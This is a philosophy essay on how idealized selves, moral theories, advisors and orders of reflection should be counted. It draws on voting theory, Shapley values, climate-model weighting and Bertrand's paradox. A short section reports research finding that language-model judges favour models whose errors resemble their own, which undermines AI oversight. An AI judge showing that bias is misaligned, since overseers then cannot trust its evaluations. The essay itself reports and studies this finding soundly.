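Horne argues that ideal selves are numerous and need not be dull. As part of that argument, Horne says that idealization produces as many ideal selves as there are consistent starting sets of desires and values in the person's actual outlook, and that a set may contain just one value. Someone looking for a list of equally eligible selves could easily try to use these sets to get one, though Horne doesn't propose drawing from them at random.

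Suppose Ana has three values: family loyalty (L), impartial aid (I) and honesty (H). L and I conflict because each would determine who gets the whole estate, while H is compatible with both. This gives five non-empty consistent sets: {L}, {I}, {H}, {L, H} and {I, H}. If each set is equally likely to be drawn, family loyalty and impartial aid each get a share of 2/5, because each is in two sets. The remaining set, {H}, doesn't determine who should get the money.

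Impartial aid could equally be listed as two values, relieving suffering (I₁) and preventing early death (I₂). They are compatible with each other and with honesty (H), but each conflicts with L. Seven consistent sets now leave out L, one for each non-empty selection from I₁, I₂ and H. Only {L} and {L, H} include it. L's share has dropped from 2/5 to 2/9, even though Ana cares about her family exactly as much as before.

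Dividing impartial aid into more components makes this worse. With *k* compatible components there are 2^(*k*+1) + 1 consistent sets, and L is still in only two of them. L's share is 2/17 with three components and 2/2049, or about a tenth of one percent, with ten. Someone who wants the strangers to win can therefore get that result just by describing their side of the case in more detail.

One repair is to count only the *maximal* consistent sets, those to which Ana could not add another of her values without a contradiction. These are {L, H} and {I, H} in the original description, and {L, H} and {I₁, I₂, H} after the division, so L gets 1/2 both times.

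The repair assumes that an ideal self keeps as many of the person's present values as consistency allows. Horne again doubts that a theorist can require this. A version of Ana devoted only to her family may be narrow, but a theorist who excludes that version has to explain why a self with broader values is more ideal.

Using maximal sets also protects against only some redescriptions. Suppose the two parts of impartial aid are a hospital and a school, and each needs the entire estate. They then conflict with each other as well as with L, so the maximal sets are {L, H}, {hospital, H} and {school, H}, and L's share falls to 1/3. Whether Ana has one value or two here seems to depend on whether she thinks of herself as wanting to help strangers or to fund particular institutions, and she could sincerely say either.

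We could count either the sets of values that ideal selves start with or the sets they end up with. These can differ because Horne expects an ideal self to acquire new values that follow from the ones it starts with. If loyalty to her family would lead Ana to value honesty, then {L} develops into {L, H}, and two of the five starting sets end up the same. That leaves four distinct end sets, only one of which contains L, so L's share is 1/4 instead of the 2/5 we get by counting starting sets.

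| Method of counting | Number of options | Share with L |
|---|---|---|
| consistent sets, I as one value | 5 | 2/5 |
| consistent sets, I as two compatible values | 9 | 2/9 |
| maximal sets, either description above | 2 | 1/2 |
| maximal sets, I as two conflicting projects | 3 | 1/3 |
| end points, if L leads to H | 4 | 1/4 |

### Giving options a size

Duplicates among the options being voted on also cause trouble. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates *clones*. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord encountered them in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) while working out how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend a version of the Borda count used in the democratic solution. An option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. The option's total is the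 sum of these scores, each multiplied by the person's confidence in the theory.

An example by the philosopher Graham Oddie illustrates the trouble. A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She is 40% confident in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She is 30% confident in a simple Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal. She is 30% confident in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last. The scores are 50 for flicking, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing, so she should flick the switch.

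Sophie then notices that she can flick the switch left or right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, doing nothing ranks above one more option on the Kantian theories and below one more on the utilitarian one. This adds 60 − 40 = 20 points to its score, raising it to 60. Each way of flicking the switch still scores 50, because the two tie with each other. She should now do nothing, only because the switch moves in two directions.

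MacAskill and colleagues solve this with a measure that gives each option a size. An option's score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it, rather than their number. If each of the original three options has size 1/3, flicking scores 16⅔ and doing nothing scores 13⅓. Dividing flicking into left and right also divides its size, for example into 1/6 and 1/6, so the scores don't change. The two parts can be unequal as long as they add up to 1/3.

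In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, Muehlhauser asked MacAskill to explain the idea, and MacAskill gave an even smaller example. A theory ranks A above B, and each has size 0.5, so A's score is 0.5 (he leaves out the subtraction for simplicity). If B turns out to be two equally good options of size 0.25 each, A's score is 0.25 + 0.25, which is still 0.5. MacAskill credits the suggestion to Owen Cotton-Barratt. He guesses that voting theorists hadn't thought of it because they assume all candidates have the same size.

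The same device protects a method for comparing theories that measure value on unrelated scales. Ana might need such a method if her ideal selves have very different values, since the calculations of average satisfaction assumed a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's values so that all the theories have the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In their example, one theory gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54, so neither needs rescaling.

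If the last option becomes two, the first theory's variance rises to 59.2 and the second's to about 66.2. The second theory's numbers would then have to shrink, and it would lose influence because of a change that neither theory considers important. With sizes attached to the options, both variances remain at 54. (Comparing theories by the gap between their best and worst options would also survive duplication, since copies don't change the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues reject that method because it gives far too much influence to theories that sort nearly every option into very good or very bad.)

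### Is there a natural size?

Using a measure to give each option a size keeps the Borda scores from changing when someone divides an option, but it doesn't determine what the sizes should be. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep the Borda rule from depending implausibly on irrelevant empirical features of the situation.

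Sophie's case shows how this could happen, because the winner depends on the sizes of the three options. MacAskill and colleagues remark that their argument would work equally well if the sizes were unequal, which is true of the protection against splitting. Let *c* be the size of pushing the man. The score for flicking minus the score for doing nothing is 70*c* − 20, so flicking wins only if *c* is more than 2/7 (about 0.29). It wins when all three options have size 1/3. If pushing has size 1/4 and the other two have 3/8 each, doing nothing wins, 12.5 to 10.

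So Sophie can't choose between flicking the switch and doing nothing until she knows the size of another option, pushing somebody off a bridge. Suppose she measures an option by the range of bodily movements that would carry it out. She might then have to flick the switch if the bridge is wide enough to push the man from many angles, and do nothing if it is narrow, even though the bridge's width is irrelevant to whether she should flick the switch.

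A defender of the measure can reply that rough sizes are good enough. MacAskill tells Muehlhauser that size is intuitive, since drinking tea tomorrow clearly covers more possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at three o'clock with one's left hand. But the second option is part of the first, so any measure would rank them that way. Intuition helps much less in comparing flicking a switch with pushing a man, where neither is part of the other. The reply is convincing when one option leads by a wide margin, but it doesn't help Sophie, whose decision changes somewhere between 1/4 and 1/3.

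Another reply is to get the sizes from the rankings instead of from the physical world. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticizes the ordinary Borda rule for being sensitive to clones and to options that everyone considers inferior to some other option. Pushing the man is nearly an option of the second kind, since none of Sophie's theories ranks it above flicking and two rank it below. Nehring instead lets each option's weight depend on the whole pattern of preferences. The width of the bridge then makes no difference unless it matters according to one of the theories. But someone still has to choose the rule that turns preferences into weights, and defend it against other rules that would also discount clones.

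Tarsney would drop sizes and use the *McKelvey uncovered set*, which depends only on pairwise contests. Roughly, option A covers option B if A beats B head to head and does at least as well as B against every other option. An option is acceptable if no other option covers it. Sophie is 60% confident in theories that rank doing nothing first, so doing nothing beats both flicking and pushing and is the only uncovered option. It would still be the only one if the switch could move in a hundred directions.

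MacAskill and colleagues object to rules of this general kind, which always elect an option that beats every other one, if there is one. Under such rules, becoming more confident in a theory can change the winner to an option that this theory considers worse. Tarsney thinks his rule mostly escapes this objection. But the rule doesn't help anyone hoping to avoid a lottery in the case of Rome, Athens and Lisbon, where each city beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three are uncovered.

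### When two theories are one

These methods deal with duplicate options on the ballot, but the three pupils are duplicate voters. MacAskill and colleagues say in a note that they see no way to use a measure to solve the corresponding problem for moral theories.

Under a rule called *My Favourite Theory*, a person follows the theory she is most confident in. Suppose Ana is 40% confident in an ethics of family obligation and 60% confident in an impartial ethics, so she follows the impartial one. Then she learns that impartial ethics comes in two versions, which differ over some technical question, and she divides her confidence equally between them. Family obligation is now her favourite theory, at 40% against 30% for each version of impartial ethics.

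*In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, gives a test for when two theories count as one. A person should treat them as the same theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Ana is certain that the technical question will never affect anything she does, the two versions count as one theory, their 30% shares add up to 60%, and impartial ethics is her favourite theory again.

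The test gives an answer without appealing to vague similarities, but it depends heavily on the word "certain". If Ana has even a tiny chance of one day facing a choice where the two versions disagree, they count as separate theories today, for every decision she makes. A choice she will almost certainly never face could therefore reverse the decision about her will.

Ana can try the same test on her five advisors. If the will is the only decision she has left, the three pupils never disagree in any way that matters to her, so they count as one option. The same is true of the two independent advisors. Equal chances then give F a probability of 1/2, which is neither of the earlier answers. With only one decision to make, the test amounts to counting distinct recommendations, so F would still get 1/2 if a hundred advisors favoured S.

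The test is less of a problem in its original setting because degrees of confidence add up. When two theories merge, their combined share is the sum of their earlier shares. When advisors have equal chances, merging two of them leaves the pair with a single chance, and the others gain. Ana could avoid this by assigning shares to groups before dividing them. If she gives the teacher's school 1/3 and then divides that among the pupils at 1/9 each, the school's total would stay at 1/3 even if the number of pupils changed. A measure over advisors would also keep later divisions from changing a group's total, but it wouldn't determine whether the school should have started with 1/3 or 3/5.

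(In later work, Gustafsson raises a separate difficulty for My Favourite Theory, which also affects the Borda rule and the method of equal variances. Each of them can recommend a series of choices that is worse than another available series according to every theory the person takes seriously.)

### Partial duplicates

Advisors can be partly alike, and one could discount them according to how similar they are. Climate scientists have developed a way of doing this for the collections of computer models they use to make projections. Many of these models share code and assumptions because research groups borrow from each other. If every model counted equally, a model with several close relatives in the collection would have its quirks counted too heavily.

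In 2017, Knutti, Sedláček, Sanderson and colleagues proposed weighting models by both quality and independence. Each model gets a score that rises with how well it reproduces past observations, and its weight is that score divided by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to all the other models. Similarity is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 as two models' outputs diverge. A model with one exact copy and no similarity to the rest therefore gets half the weight it would have had without the copy, so the pair counts as one model.

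If Ana's advisors are equal in quality, the scheme gives each pupil a weight of 1/(1 + 2*s*), where *s* is the similarity between any two pupils. If the independent advisors are similar to nobody, each gets a weight of 1.

| Similarity *s* between pupils | Combined weight of the three | F's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Counting by person and counting by school are now the two ends of one scale, so Ana no longer has to choose between them, but she does need a value for *s*. In the climate scheme, *s* = exp(−(distance/radius)²), where the distance is between two models and the *radius* sets how close they have to be to count as similar. If the distance between any two pupils is 1 and the radius is also 1, *s* is about 0.37 and F gets 46%. With a radius of 0.8, *s* is about 0.21 and F gets 51%, so a modest change in the radius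 reverses the majority.

Climate scientists have some help in choosing the radius. They can run one model several times from slightly different starting conditions and check that the scheme recognizes the runs as near-duplicates. They can also compare models with the recorded climate. Brunner, Pendergrass, Lehner and colleagues (2020) weighted a recent collection of models by both performance and independence. In a very-high-emissions scenario, this lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century, relative to 1995–2014, from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, mainly because some of the models that projected the most warming did worse against past observations. Ana has no such record to compare idealizations with, unless idealization is truth-tracking.

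### Agreement among language models

Research on language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) shows that counting apparently separate advisors can be misleading. People increasingly ask several models the same question, or use one to judge another's answers, hoping that their mistakes will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by comparing more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of test results and a task in which models screened job applications.

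They mainly asked how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard the figure was 60%. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More surprisingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs. A panel made up of the best model from each of five companies may therefore provide fewer than five independent opinions.

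*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible result. It measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and mistakes overlapped more among more capable models. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed, but because the overlap increased with capability, there is little reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

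Both teams looked at mistakes because shared errors are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. Two excellent advisors will agree on most questions simply because they are both right, and that doesn't make them duplicates. But if idealization is constitutive and all Ana's advisors inform her accurately, their verdicts contain no mistakes to compare. She can see that the three pupils agree, but she can't use errors to tell whether they agree because they were all good at helping her reflect or because they all had the same teacher.

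Ana could instead discount the pupils because of where they learned their views. This makes sense when the influence is as obvious as a shared teacher, but it is harder to apply to people who grew up in the same country, read the same newspapers or studied the same subject. Even her two supposedly independent advisors may have read the same famous essay on helping distant strangers.

Discounting can also remove weight that Ana would want to keep. Suppose that nine out of ten careful ways of idealizing her lead to nearly the same devoted grandmother, because she is deeply loyal. A scheme that treats the nine as copies would cut their combined share from 90% to 50%. Yet their agreement seems to reflect Ana's character, which a subjectivist wants to affect the result. The pupils, by contrast, agree because of something that happened to them in a classroom. A similarity measure gives the same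 number in both cases, so Ana has to decide for herself which kinds of agreement should count.

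## Drawing an order of reflection at random

Ana might drop the advisors and return to her own three considerations: the forty years of family letters (A), the arguments for treating strangers and relatives alike (B), and the visit to the people the money would help (C). She can take these in only six orders, so her options are easier to list than a set of advisors was. But she ends with the same information in every order, so it may seem strange that her values would depend on the order.

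### Living one life after another

Many theories hold that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Rosati (1995) calls these *Ideal Advisor* accounts. They seem to let us compare very different lives, because the advisor knows what each would be like. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article that the advisor has to understand these lives imaginatively as well as intellectually.

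Reading about a life may not be enough for that. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, therefore considers an advisor who lives the possible lives in turn. But each life changes how she experiences the next, so different orders can give her different experiences. Suppose one life is in a remote village and another is in a city. If she starts in the village, she can learn what it is like to know nothing else, and then what it is like to move to the city. If she starts in the city, she can never learn what it is like to know only the village.

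Sobel also considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88, a pseudonymous co-author, set out Sobel's objections in a post on the forum LessWrong. The advisor would remember each life from a perspective very unlike the one she had while living it, so she might misjudge it. The process might also drive her insane. And amnesia may not remove the order effects, because the first memories to return could affect how she sees the rest if they return one at a time.

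*Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, collects replies to Sobel and Rosati. One is that an advisor with a good enough memory could appreciate all the viewpoints. But she would still remember them from the viewpoint she ended up with after reflecting, and the order of reflection affects which viewpoint that is. Another reply is that we shouldn't demand more precision when comparing whole lives than we manage in ordinary judgments. This is reasonable if order changes only close comparisons, but Ana's comparison may well be close.

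Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the advisor has to live the lives. In a comment on *ideal advisor theories and personal cev*, he points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and that this gives nobody a reason to supply him with it. He would rather model how his present values judge possible future experiences, which would avoid living lives in sequence. But Ana has to take in her letters and arguments one at a time, and order can affect how people judge even a few short paragraphs.

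### Order effects in philosophers and language models

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two other groups hypothetical cases about side effects, omissions and moral luck (for instance, whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely). Changing the order of the cases changed judgments by similar amounts in all three groups.

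Their follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two runaway-train cases like Sophie's in random order and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case was Switch, where someone diverts the train. The other was either Push, where someone shoves a hiker in front of it, or Drop, where someone drops a person onto the track through a trapdoor. The researchers asked half the participants to consider opposing arguments and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

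The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means "neither good nor bad", reading another case first moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came before Push, 24% of participants gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. The instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with the cases, claimed expertise, or already having a stable opinion. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), reports that later work confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

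These ratings are not quite the evidence Ana needs, though, because people who rated Switch first hadn't read the other case yet, so the two groups had different information. A closer parallel is a question participants answered after reading all the cases, about whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% or 46% of philosophers said yes, depending on the order of the earlier cases. In the follow-up, 59% or 62% did, which is not a reliable difference. So we have good evidence that order affects judgments along the way, but mixed evidence that the effect lasts once people have seen the same cases. These experiments also take only minutes, whereas months of reflection might erase an early impression or give Ana time to build on it.

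Researchers can test a language model in one order, then test it in the other without it remembering the first test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) varied the order of scenarios about people in different professions. The effect of order, measured by partial eta squared (a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1), was 0.12 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.27 for GPT-4o. In an earlier experiment with human participants, it was 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The developers have since released several generations of models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

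A model's verdict can even depend on whether it is requested before or after the explanation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of change systematically altered whom models blamed in everyday dilemmas, mostly in borderline cases. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are generally more sensitive to order than people. That study asked models which of two situations was morally worse and presented every pair in both orders.

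### Equal chances for every order

Using both orders equally often is the simplest case of a general method, which is to give every order the same probability. There are *n*! orders of *n* considerations, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, so each order has a probability of 1/*n*!. Ten considerations have 3,628,800 orders, but Ana can draw one without listing them all by writing each consideration on a card and shuffling the cards.

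Shuffling the considerations gives each one the same chance of coming first, and any two are equally likely to come in either order. Neither Ana nor anyone who might benefit from the order has to choose it. If her daughter delivers the letters early, hoping that Ana will read them before anything else, shuffling removes that advantage.

However, researchers who test models in both orders usually want to measure a judgment they assume already exists, and they use both orders so that the distortions cancel. If a model always picks whichever situation comes first, each situation wins half the time, and the researchers can conclude that the model shows no preference between the two. For an idealizing subjectivist, each of Ana's six orders may be a complete idealization rather than a distorted measurement, in which case averaging them wouldn't uncover a verdict she had all along.

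In Ana's case, the first consideration she reflects on determines her verdict, and only the letters lead her to favour her family (F) over strangers (S). The probability of F is therefore the chance that the letters come first, which is 1/3.

But the letters are from two sources, her late husband and her children, and she could split them between two cards without changing which letters she reads. Four cards have 24 orders, and 12 of these start with letters, so F rises to 1/2. If she split the same letters into forty cards, one for each year, F would rise to 40/42, or about 95%.

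An obvious fix is to keep the two sets of letters together as a *block*, so that she always reads one straight after the other. This leaves 12 orders, four of which start with letters, so the probability of F returns to 1/3.

| What Ana shuffles | Possible orders | Orders that start with letters | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters, arguments, visit | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| husband's letters, children's letters, arguments, visit | 24 | 12 | 1/2 |
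| the same four, with the letters in one block | 12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| letters, arguments, visit, with the arguments and visit in one block | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |

Choosing which cards and blocks to use requires deciding what counts as one option, as with the pupils of one teacher. Random orders, however, have their own literature in the part of game theory about sharing credit.

### Sharing credit among players

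Suppose Alan, Beth and Carl each know the combination of a safe containing $300,000, so any one of them can open it alone. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now the standard way to divide the money in such cases. He imagined the players arriving one by one, and credited each with the amount their arrival adds to what the group can earn. A player's share is the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival.

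Let *U*(*S*) be what a group *S* can earn by itself. If *S* is the group already present when Alan arrives, Alan gets *U*(*S* with Alan) − *U*(*S*). His *Shapley value* is the average of this difference over all *n*! orders. For the safe, whoever arrives first adds $300,000 and the others add nothing. Each player comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets $100,000. Alan's share is 1/3 for the same reason that F has a probability of 1/3.

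Now suppose Alan tells his brother the combination. Each of the four players then gets $75,000, so the brothers together have half the money and Beth and Carl have each lost $25,000. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of trick, known as a *copier attack*. Machine learning developers use Shapley values to decide how much credit each piece of training data deserves, and someone can copy existing data to claim a share.

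Shapley proved that his value is the only one to satisfy four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to what the whole group earns.
- *Linearity*: if two games are added together, so are each player's credits.
- *Null player*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Symmetry*: two players who always add the same amount get the same credit.

All four axioms take the list of players as given. The null player axiom doesn't exclude Alan's brother, because he adds $300,000 whenever he arrives first. Symmetry then requires that he get as much as Beth. The axioms pick out one division for three players and another for four, but they don't determine whether the brother should count as a player. Similarly, they don't determine whether Ana should treat her husband's letters and her children's letters as one consideration or two.

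Giving every order an equal chance depends especially on the symmetry axiom. Lee and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Robert Weber that drops symmetry, keeps the other three axioms, and adds that nobody gets negative credit in a game where extra players never do harm. Under these conditions, credits must come from averaging over orders, but the orders can have any probabilities. Restoring symmetry gives the same credits as equal chances would. Symmetry compares players, so it relies on someone having decided who the players are.

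Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's method in 1977 to players grouped into blocks. His version shuffles the blocks, then the players within each block. If Alan and his brother form a block, it comes first a third of the time and they share $100,000. Beth and Carl get $100,000 each, as they did before the brother was added. Symmetry applies both between blocks and between the members of a block.

Ana used this repair for her letters. It needs a list of blocks, just as Shapley's method needs a list of players. In game theory, a block often represents something people have done, such as forming a union that bargains for its members. Ana has nothing comparable to settle her blocks. She could keep the two sets of letters together because both lead her to F, but then the arguments and the visit also belong together, since both lead her to S, and the probability of F returns to 1/2. She could instead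 keep the letters together because both sets come from her family, but then she should check whether one charity both supplied the arguments and arranged the visit.

A block also excludes some sensible ways of reflecting. Ana might read her husband's letters, visit the people the money would help, and only then read her children's letters. Someone who puts the letters in one block to protect the 1/3 has to rule out this order, although nothing seems wrong with it as a way to think about a will.

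Weights avoid this problem. Suppose each set of letters has weight 1/2, and the arguments and the visit each have weight 1. If Ana draws the first consideration with probabilities proportional to these weights, the chance that it is a set of letters is (1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 1/3. She can draw the rest the same way, and all 24 orders remain possible.

In the weighted version of Shapley's method that Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet studied in 1987, the draw runs in the opposite direction. As Lee and colleagues explain, it fills the last place first and works backward, so players with large weights tend to come late. With the same four weights, Ana would start with letters 11 times in 15, and F would have a probability of about 73%. She therefore has to choose the direction of the draw as well as the weights.

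### When one consideration has to come first

Suppose next that the arguments are replies to a letter in which Ana's husband explained why the money should stay in the family. They would make no sense to her until she had read the letters. If we again treat the letters as one consideration, the three remaining orders are ABC, ACB and CAB.

She could write the three orders on three cards and draw one, in which case C comes first with probability 1/3. Or she could choose each step at random from whatever she is ready for. At the start she is ready for A or C, so each comes first with probability 1/2. If she starts with C, the rest of the order is forced, so CAB has probability 1/2. If she starts with A, she is then ready for B or C, so ABC and ACB each have probability 1/4.

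Both draws could fairly be called uniform, since one gives equal chances to whole orders and the other to the steps available at each point. Filling the places from last to first, as Kalai and Samet did, gives a third result. Either B or C can come last, so each gets 1/2. If C is last, the order must be ABC. If B is last, A and C are equally likely to fill the place before it.

| | Equal chances for whole orders | Equal chances at each step | Equal chances at each step, working backwards |
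|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ACB | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| CAB | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of F | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Lee and colleagues point out that the backward draw with equal weights doesn't generally make whole orders equally likely. To make them so, they multiply the probability of each step by the number of players available for it. For ABC, two players are available for the last place and only one for each of the others, so its probability of 1/2 is multiplied by 2 to give 1. For ACB and CAB, two players are available at each of two steps, so their probabilities of 1/4 are multiplied by 4, which also gives 1. Scaling the three values to add up to 1 gives each order a probability of 1/3. This adjustment is an improvement only if one already wants whole orders to be equally likely.

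In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern gave an axiomatic case for giving all permitted orders equal chances. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) explains the main concept they used, a player's *hierarchical strength* in a group, which is the proportion of permitted orders in which that player comes last among the group's members. Among A, B and C, for example, B has a strength of 2/3, C has 1/3 and A has 0. Faigle and Kern require credit in certain basic games to be divided in proportion to hierarchical strength. Together with efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, this requirement leaves only the value produced by equal chances.

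As an argument for Ana, this looks circular, because hierarchical strength already counts every permitted order once. Symmetry is a less circular assumption, but *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) notes that it is too weak to single out Faigle and Kern's value. In Ana's case, A has to come before B and C is free, so no two of them occupy the same position and symmetry doesn't require any two to be treated alike.

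The whole-order and step-by-step draws sometimes give the same probabilities. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) describes a game with three players and four permitted orders: 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Player 1 or player 3 can start, and either start leaves two ways to continue, so both draws give every order a probability of 1/4. In Ana's case the probabilities differ because starting with A leaves two ways to continue and starting with C leaves only one.

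This suggests a reason to prefer the step-by-step draw. Suppose someone adds an appendix (D) to the letters, which Ana can read at any point after them. Six of the eight permitted orders now start with A, so under the whole-order draw F rises from 2/3 to 3/4, even though D always comes too late to affect the verdict. Under the step-by-step draw, A and C are still the only ways to start, so F stays at 1/2. The step-by-step draw also suits reflection that raises unexpected questions, since Ana can choose at random between possible next steps without knowing where they will lead.

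On the other hand, someone who thinks that every complete idealization should count equally for Ana should object that CAB is twice as likely as ABC only because it has fewer branches. The objection is weaker if ABC and ACB leave her with the same outlook, because the whole-order draw then gives that outlook a two-thirds chance.

The argument from the appendix also works only if the first consideration fixes the verdict. For a person who is swayed most by whatever she meets last, the backward draw has the same advantage. Adding another piece of reading that she must finish before B raises B's chance of coming last from 2/3 to 3/4 under the whole-order draw, but leaves it at 1/2 under the backward draw. So which draw is unaffected by irrelevant additions depends on how order affects the person.

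Finally, "B makes sense only after A" may be a matter of degree. Ana could probably follow some of the arguments without the letters. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by making orders that break a rule less likely instead of impossible. Suppose the three orders with A before B have weight 1 each, and the three with B before A have weight *r* each. F then has a probability of 2/(3 + 3*r*). This is 1/3 if the rule doesn't matter at all (*r* = 1), 1/2 if breaking it cuts an order's weight to a third, and 2/3 if the rule is absolute (*r* = 0). Lee and colleagues treat the strength of such rules as the evaluator's preference, because there is usually no further result to check the credits against. If idealization is constitutive, Ana is in the same position. She can ask how much of the arguments she would understand without the letters,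 but she would still have to decide how much less weight to give the orders that put the arguments before the letters.

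## Conditions that vary by degree

Ana can draw an order of reflection by shuffling cards because the number of orders is finite. The length of her reflection could be anything from 1 to 100 years, and no deck could hold a card for every length because there is always another length between any two. Her verdict changes from her family (F) to strangers (S) at ten years, so to give F a probability, she has to decide what share of the range lies below ten years.

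The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this difficulty in 1888 with a puzzle about circles. As Shackel explains, Bertrand thought that telling someone to choose at random from infinitely many possibilities doesn't tell them enough.

### A random chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, then pick a random chord. How likely is this chord to be longer than the triangle's sides?

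One way to answer is to start the chord at a corner of the triangle and let it end anywhere on the circle with equal probability. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite its starting point, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to fix the chord's direction and choose its distance from the centre uniformly between 0 and the radius *r*. Each side of the triangle is *r*/2 from the centre, and chords closer than that are longer than the sides, so the probability is 1/2.

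Bertrand's remaining method picks the chord's midpoint uniformly at random from inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint falls within *r*/2 of the centre. That region is a circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

An event can have only one probability, so if all three methods apply the principle of indifference correctly, then 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4.

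In all three methods, a chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance *d* from the centre is less than *r*/2. The methods differ in which quantity they spread the probability over evenly. The second method uses *d*. The midpoint method uses *d*², because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. The first method uses the angle between the chord and the circle's tangent at the starting point. A chord at *r*/2 is halfway along the range of *d* but a quarter of the way along the range of *d*².

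Some philosophers have tried to eliminate one or more of the answers. Shackel rejects the midpoint method because all the circle's diameters share a midpoint, so together they get a probability of zero. But the chord also has zero probability of being a diameter under the other methods, so this seems a weak reason to reject only that one. Even without the midpoint method, the answers 1/3 and 1/2 would still contradict each other.

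Rowbottom (2013), in *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, objects that none of the three methods covers every possible chord, and concludes that the paradox is harder to solve than people had thought. The first method, for example, includes only chords from one corner. Shackel thinks the circle's symmetry can justify this shortcut, since the proportion of longer chords should be the same from every starting point. He compares it to estimating how much of a stick of striped candy is pink by looking at one slice.

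The philosopher Franz Brentano thought 1/4 was the right answer. *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel 2024) reconstructs his argument from unpublished manuscripts. Brentano noticed that when a diameter turns about the centre, points on its outer half travel three times as far on average as points on its inner half. The shorter chords cross the outer half, so he counted them three times. This changes the second method's ratio of longer to shorter chords from 1:1 to 1:3, for a probability of 1/4. Shackel points out that the same correction changes the first method's ratio from 1:2 to 1:6, for a probability of 1/7. Brentano used a different correction there, without explaining where it came from.

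### Cubes, wine and water

The problem doesn't depend on geometry. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks for the probability that a cube's edge is no more than 1 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which is up to 4 cm². An edge of 1 cm gives a face of 1 cm², so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If every volume up to 8 cm³ is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

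These answers differ because equal increases in edge length don't produce equal increases in volume. Increasing the edge from 0 to 1 cm adds 1 cm³ to the cube, while increasing it from 1 to 2 cm adds 7 cm³.

An example from the mathematician Richard von Mises uses ratios instead of powers. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. What is the probability that at least half of the mixture is water?

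| Quantity spread evenly | Range | Value when at least half is water | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| water as a share of the total | 1/10 to 9/10 | 1/2 or more | 1/2 |
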